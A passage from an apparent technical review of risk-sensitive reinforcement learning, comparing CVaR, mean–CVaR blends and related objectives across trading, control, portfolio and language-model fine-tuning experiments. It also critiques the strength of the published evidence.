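Moghimi and Ku also calculate how the agent's attitude to risk changes during a run. Let p be the chance, given what has happened so far, that the total return will end below the original α-quantile. If the return distribution has no atoms, a CVaR agent acts as if it were maximising CVaR at level p. In one trading run that started at α = 0.5, p fell to 0.17 after the first trade, later rose to 0.82 and ended at 0.

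For a blend, their formula changes the weight on CVaR as well, to

$$\lambda' = \frac{\lambda\,p/\alpha}{1-\lambda+\lambda\,p/\alpha}.$$

With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, an agent with p = 0.1 gives CVaR a weight of one third, and an agent with p = 0.6 gives it three quarters. Good luck makes both pure CVaR agents and blend agents focus on more extreme outcomes, but blend agents also give those outcomes less weight.

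### Trading: a real compromise

In the trading task, an asset's price fluctuates but tends to return to 1. The agent can buy or sell up to 2 units at each of ten steps, and it pays a penalty for anything it still holds at the end. Moghimi and Ku fixed the blend at α = 0.2 and λ = 0.5. The figures after ± are standard deviations across training runs.

| Trained on | Mean return | CVaR, α = 0.2 | Blend score, λ = 0.5 |
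| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1.43 ± 0.03 | −1.36 ± 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Blend | 1.11 ± 0.08 | −0.68 ± 0.19 | 0.22 |
| CVaR | 0.56 ± 0.08 | −0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.17 |

Only the objective differs between the rows, so this comparison isolates the effect of the mean term. Switching from the mean to the blend lowers average return by 0.32 and improves the tail by 0.68. Switching from the blend to pure CVaR lowers average return by another 0.55 and improves the tail by only another 0.47.

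The blend-trained trader has the highest blend score of these three policies for any λ between about 0.32 and 0.54, unlike Policy B in the earlier example, a compromise that no blend would select. Randomising between the other two policies to match the trader's CVaR of −0.68 would give a mean of at most 0.92, well below the trader's 1.11.

Policies trained on two other objectives did about as well on this blend as the policy trained on it. The one trained on a spectral measure with smoothly declining weights scored 0.23, and the one trained on a mixture of three CVaR levels scored 0.24. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. In this task, avoiding the two extremes matters much more than choosing a particular compromise.

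### Landing in the wind

The second task is a simulated lunar lander in gusty wind, with the same α and λ and five training runs per objective.

| Trained on | Mean return | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 27.4 ± 12.9 | −8.1 ± 17.4 |
| Blend | 31.7 ± 11.2 | −2.9 ± 20.6 |
| CVaR | 22.3 ± 12.7 | −13.5 ± 14.5 |

The policies trained on CVaR have the worst CVaR of the three. An exact optimiser of CVaR would do at least as well as the other two, so if the difference is real, training failed. Moghimi and Ku blame blindness to success and recommend giving the mean some weight. But the blend beats CVaR in the tail by only 10.7 points, with a standard error of about 11 if the runs are independent, so five runs are too few to establish that adding the mean improved the tail.

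The same experiment also shows why comparisons of objectives have to use the same algorithm. QR-DQN, a standard distributional method trained on the mean, had a CVaR of −24.8, about 22 points worse than the blend. Replacing QR-DQN with Moghimi and Ku's algorithm, while keeping the mean as the only objective, closes almost 17 of those points. Changing the objective to the blend accounts for the other 5.

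### Varying the blend weight

Both tasks used a single blend. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) varied λ from 0 to 1 with α fixed at 0.2. It used an actor-critic method, in which one network (the critic) learns the distribution of returns and another (the actor) chooses actions. This allows continuous actions, such as the share of a portfolio to put in each asset.

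To improve the actor, the method estimates how a small change in its action would shift each possible return. It then multiplies each shift by the weight the blend gives to that return's rank in the original distribution. At λ = 0.8, the weight is 4.2 for returns in the worst fifth and 0.2 for the rest. At λ = 1, the weights are 5 and 0, so the actor gets no signal from returns outside the tail.

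The task was to divide money between a US stock fund, a gold fund and cash, with a cost of 0.25% on every trade. Each episode lasted 63 trading days, and the prices covered 2005 to 2024. The learner trained *offline*, which means it used a stored set of past decisions and could not try new actions. Those decisions came from training an earlier agent on the first 80% of the price history. The method penalizes the policy for departing from the actions in the data.

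The scores below are averages over five training runs. A score of 0 corresponds to the average return of a random policy, and 100 to that of an expert policy. The test period is the last 20% of the price history.

| λ | Mean, training period | CVaR, training period | Mean, test period | CVaR, test period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93.9 ± 1.4 | 6.9 ± 3.1 | 99.2 ± 0.7 | 0.9 ± 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 92.5 ± 2.4 | 8.3 ± 3.2 | 97.7 ± 2.3 | 3.6 ± 5.4 |
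| 0.4 | 91.6 ± 4.7 | 11.5 ± 8.5 | 96.3 ± 6.1 | 5.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.6 | 88.7 ± 4.6 | 14.4 ± 15.1 | 94.3 ± 5.7 | 11.7 ± 15.5 |
| 0.8 | 80.3 ± 5.4 | 28.6 ± 24.4 | 84.5 ± 8.8 | 30.7 ± 15.9 |
| 1 | 80.8 ± 11.3 | 22.7 ± 48.0 | 87.4 ± 16.5 | 33.2 ± 40.6 |

As λ rises from 0 to 0.8, the mean falls and the tail improves in both periods. After conversion back to log-returns, the test-period average falls from about 2.7% to 1.1% per quarter, and the average of the worst fifth of quarters rises from about −8.0% to −4.8%. Most of the change comes between λ = 0.6 and λ = 0.8.

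Moghimi and Ku attribute the better training-period CVaR at λ = 0.8 than at λ = 1 to more stable training. The averages aren't good evidence of a difference in the tail, because the 6-point gap has a standard error of about 24 and the order reverses in the test period. The spread between runs at λ = 0.8 is about half that at λ = 1 in the training period and less than half in the test period. This is consistent with the mean making training more stable, though a spread estimated from five runs is uncertain.

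They also point out that pure CVaR has the best Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the standard deviation of returns) in the test period, at 0.86 ± 0.01. This is hard to reconcile with the other results. The five runs differ greatly in CVaR but have almost identical Sharpe ratios and largest peak-to-trough losses (24.5% ± 0.2).

### The missing cash policy

Holding only cash is the passive policy in this task, because cash earns exactly zero. A return of zero corresponds to a score of about 74 on the published scale for the test period, so a cash-only policy would score about that on both the mean and CVaR, minus a small cost for selling whatever it held at the start. This is more than twice the CVaR of the policies trained on CVaR alone.

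The pure CVaR learner therefore fell far short on its own objective. This benefited its users on average, because its mean of 87 is higher than cash would give. The learners trained on blends also fell short. At λ = 0.8, the trained policy scores 0.2 × 84.5 + 0.8 × 30.7, or about 41, far below the 74 that cash would score. For any λ above about 0.25, the blend ranks cash above the policy trained on the mean. The penalty for departing from the recorded decisions may have kept the learners away from cash.

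The gradual trade-off in the table therefore reflects this training method, with its penalty and limited data. A better optimiser could move close to cash at a much lower λ, so a designer who chose λ from this table could get a far more passive policy than expected.

### When the algorithm changes too

The actor-critic paper also includes a trading task, with policies trained on pure CVaR and on a smoothly declining spectral measure but not on a blend. Its experiments on a simulated HIV treatment and three simulated robots compare blend-trained policies with standard algorithms trained on the mean. The blend version also adds a distributional critic, the running total of rewards and the utility function, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the mean term. They also include no policy trained on CVaR alone. The blend is fixed at α = 0.1 and λ = 0.6 for the HIV treatment, and at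 α = 0.2 and λ = 0.8 for the robots. Each pair in the table gives the mean score and then CVaR, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Standard algorithm, mean objective | Blend version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HIV treatment, offline | 71.8 / 37.3 | 76.0 / 43.7 |
| HalfCheetah, online | 82.2 / 76.4 | 97.7 / 93.3 |
| Walker2D, online | 82.3 / 67.0 | 97.2 / 93.6 |
| Hopper, online | 100.1 / 95.3 | 101.2 / 99.1 |
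| HalfCheetah, offline | 52.8 / 43.2 | 52.8 / 38.6 |
| Walker2D, offline | 86.3 / 69.8 | 88.7 / 81.9 |
| Hopper, offline | 68.3 / 56.6 | 54.2 / 43.4 |

Training on a blend of CVaR and the mean often gives a higher mean than training on the mean alone. Putting less weight on the mean can't raise the best achievable mean, so the gain must come from better learning, either because the algorithm changed or because the blend is easier to optimise.

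The tasks also make it easy for the mean and tail to improve together. When the simulated cheetah runs faster than a threshold speed, it has a 10% chance at each step of losing 70 points. That is an average loss of 7 points per step, while the expert policy earns only about 3.3 points per step in total. Exceeding that speed is therefore probably a bad choice even for an agent that maximizes only the mean.

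In the offline Hopper task, the blend version did worse on both measures. Moghimi and Ku suggest that low quantiles are harder to estimate because they depend on fewer samples, so an objective that puts extra weight on them adds noise. Giving the mean some weight reduces the noise but doesn't remove it, because at λ = 0.8 and α = 0.2 the worst fifth of returns still has 84% of the total weight.

### Language models with an adjustable tail

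Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. A penalty limits how far it drifts from its original behaviour. Training usually maximises the mean score, so many harmless responses can make up for a rare, very harmful one.

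Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model that takes α as an input, so that users can choose how cautious it is when they use it. The model has five small sets of extra parameters, and a small network sets the mix for each α. Another network predicts the threshold in form 2 for each prompt and α. As in return capping, all responses above the threshold count the same.

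This approach includes more of the body of the distribution by raising α instead of adding the mean. Comparing models each trained at a single α shows the effect. The table gives the CVaR of their scores at two levels on three tasks: giving harmless answers, avoiding toxic text and completing film reviews positively. Higher values are better. The models have 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

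| Task | Training α | CVaR, α = 0.2 | CVaR, α = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless answers | 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Harmless answers | 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Avoiding toxicity | 0.1 | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Avoiding toxicity | 0.9 | −0.292 | −0.094 |
| Positive reviews | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Positive reviews | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

In the two safety tasks, training on the worst 10% of responses gave better results even when the evaluation covered the worst 80%, possibly because training subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model and the evaluation scores do not. A model that drifts further can therefore score better at every level. Only the film reviews show a trade-off, with a much better tail under α = 0.1 and a better broad average under α = 0.9.

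The figures behind that trade-off are doubtful. The model trained at α = 0.9 has a reported review-score CVaR of 0.69 at level 0.6 and 0.89 at level 0.8. If both figures described the same scores, the scores between those levels would average (0.8 × 0.89 − 0.6 × 0.69)/0.2 = 1.49, but the review score is a probability and can't exceed 1. The toxicity figures for α = 0.9 narrowly fail a similar check. At least one figure is wrong unless the evaluations at different levels used different training runs, in which case chance could explain the review figures, because the runs vary by about 0.25.

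The adjustable model nearly matched separate models trained for each level. At two levels it hadn't seen in training, α = 0.2 and α = 0.8, it scored 8.54 and 9.19 on harmless answers, while the separate models scored 8.58 and 9.21. This is evidence that one model can work at several degrees of caution. These scores don't measure any loss in the mean, because even α = 0.8 leaves out the best fifth of responses.

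### Whose worst cases?

For a robot that repeats one task, the tail is the worst share of its runs. A language model's score depends both on the prompt and on the luck of the response, so "the worst 10%" can refer to two different things. Liu and colleagues compute CVaR over the possible responses to each prompt and then average over prompts:

$$E_x\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R \mid x)\big].$$

The alternative is to pool all the responses to all the prompts and take the worst fraction of the whole collection.

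Suppose 90% of prompts are ordinary, and the model's responses to them score 10 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. The other 10% are hard, and every response to them scores −5. With α = 0.1, two possible improvements have very different effects.

| | Average of per-prompt CVaRs | Pooled CVaR | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | −0.5 | −5 | 7.6 |
| Ordinary prompts always score 10 | 8.5 | −5 | 8.5 |
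| Hard prompts score −1 | −0.1 | −1 | 8.0 |

The pooled version leaves out every ordinary prompt, so the first improvement doesn't affect it. Adding the mean would fix this. The per-prompt version includes every prompt and gives extra weight to the worst responses to each one, but it weights each prompt only by how often it occurs. If one prompt in 10,000 leads to a catastrophic response every time, its weight is one in 10,000, just as it is in the mean.

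The pool is a mixture of the distributions for individual prompts, so the earlier result about mixtures implies that its CVaR is never higher than the average of their CVaRs. The average per-prompt CVaR can therefore be reassuring even when the pooled CVaR is poor.

A practical argument for the per-prompt version is that pooling treats scores from different prompts as comparable when they may not be. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, their choices don't establish whether a score of 3 on one prompt is better than a score of 2 on another. Pooling makes more sense when the score has the same meaning for every prompt, such as a measured probability of harm. A developer worried about rare dangerous requests needs either such a score and a pooled tail, or a separate objective for those requests.

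### Leaving out the best answers

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer and score it 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to a question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

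CVaR for a single question has a similar problem. If the model fails a question more than a fraction α of the time, its CVaR is 0, and a small improvement doesn't change that. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores bundles of questions. A bundle of five can score anything from 0 to 5, which gives the distribution a more useful shape.

Their objective divides the bundle scores into three bands. Scores below the α-quantile get a weight of 1 + ω, those between the α-quantile and a higher β-quantile get a weight of 1, and those above the β-quantile get none. By form 1, this is

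$$\beta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta + \omega\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha.$$

The objective mixes a broad CVaR with a narrow one. When β = 1, the broad CVaR equals the mean, so the objective is a mean–CVaR blend up to a constant factor. When β is below 1, the objective still ignores the top of the distribution and can leave ties there.

For example, suppose the α-quantile is 2, the β-quantile is 4 and ω = 1. Bundles that score 4 or 5 then have no effect on the update. A score of 3 gets a weight of −1, a score of 2 gets −2, a score of 1 gets −4 and a score of 0 gets −6. As in the CVaR policy gradient, no weight is ever positive.

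In trading, leaving out the best outcomes would ignore real profits, but a checked answer can't be better than correct. If β = 0.8 and more than 20% of bundles are already perfect, the top fifth of the distribution consists entirely of fives, which can't improve, so leaving it out loses nothing. Until the model reaches that point, the exclusion is a drawback because the objective may not reward turning a 4 into a 5.

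Ren and colleagues leave out high scores mainly to preserve exploration. Rewarding a model's common answers can make it more certain of them, and it may stop trying other lines of reasoning. They show in a simplified model that an update reduces the variety of answers when it favours those that are already likely. Giving the best bundles zero weight removes some of the pressure towards less varied answers.

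In the reported experiments, RiskPO outperforms GRPO in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images, including when the model gets several attempts at each question. But RiskPO also differs from GRPO in how it groups questions and limits each update, so this comparison doesn't show how much the choice of bands contributes. None of these papers compares pure CVaR with CVaR plus the mean for a language model while keeping the rest of the training the same.

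Bundling also gives the tail a third meaning. Every bundle in a batch has one answer to each of the same questions, so the bundles differ only by luck in the answers. But the quantiles carry over from batch to batch, so a batch of hard questions can fall almost entirely in the tail.

If every sampled answer to one question is wrong, those answers can now get negative weights. The differences in their weights come from the other questions in their bundles, so on average training pushes the model away from all of them equally. This makes other answers more likely, but the weights don't indicate which wrong answer was closest to being right.
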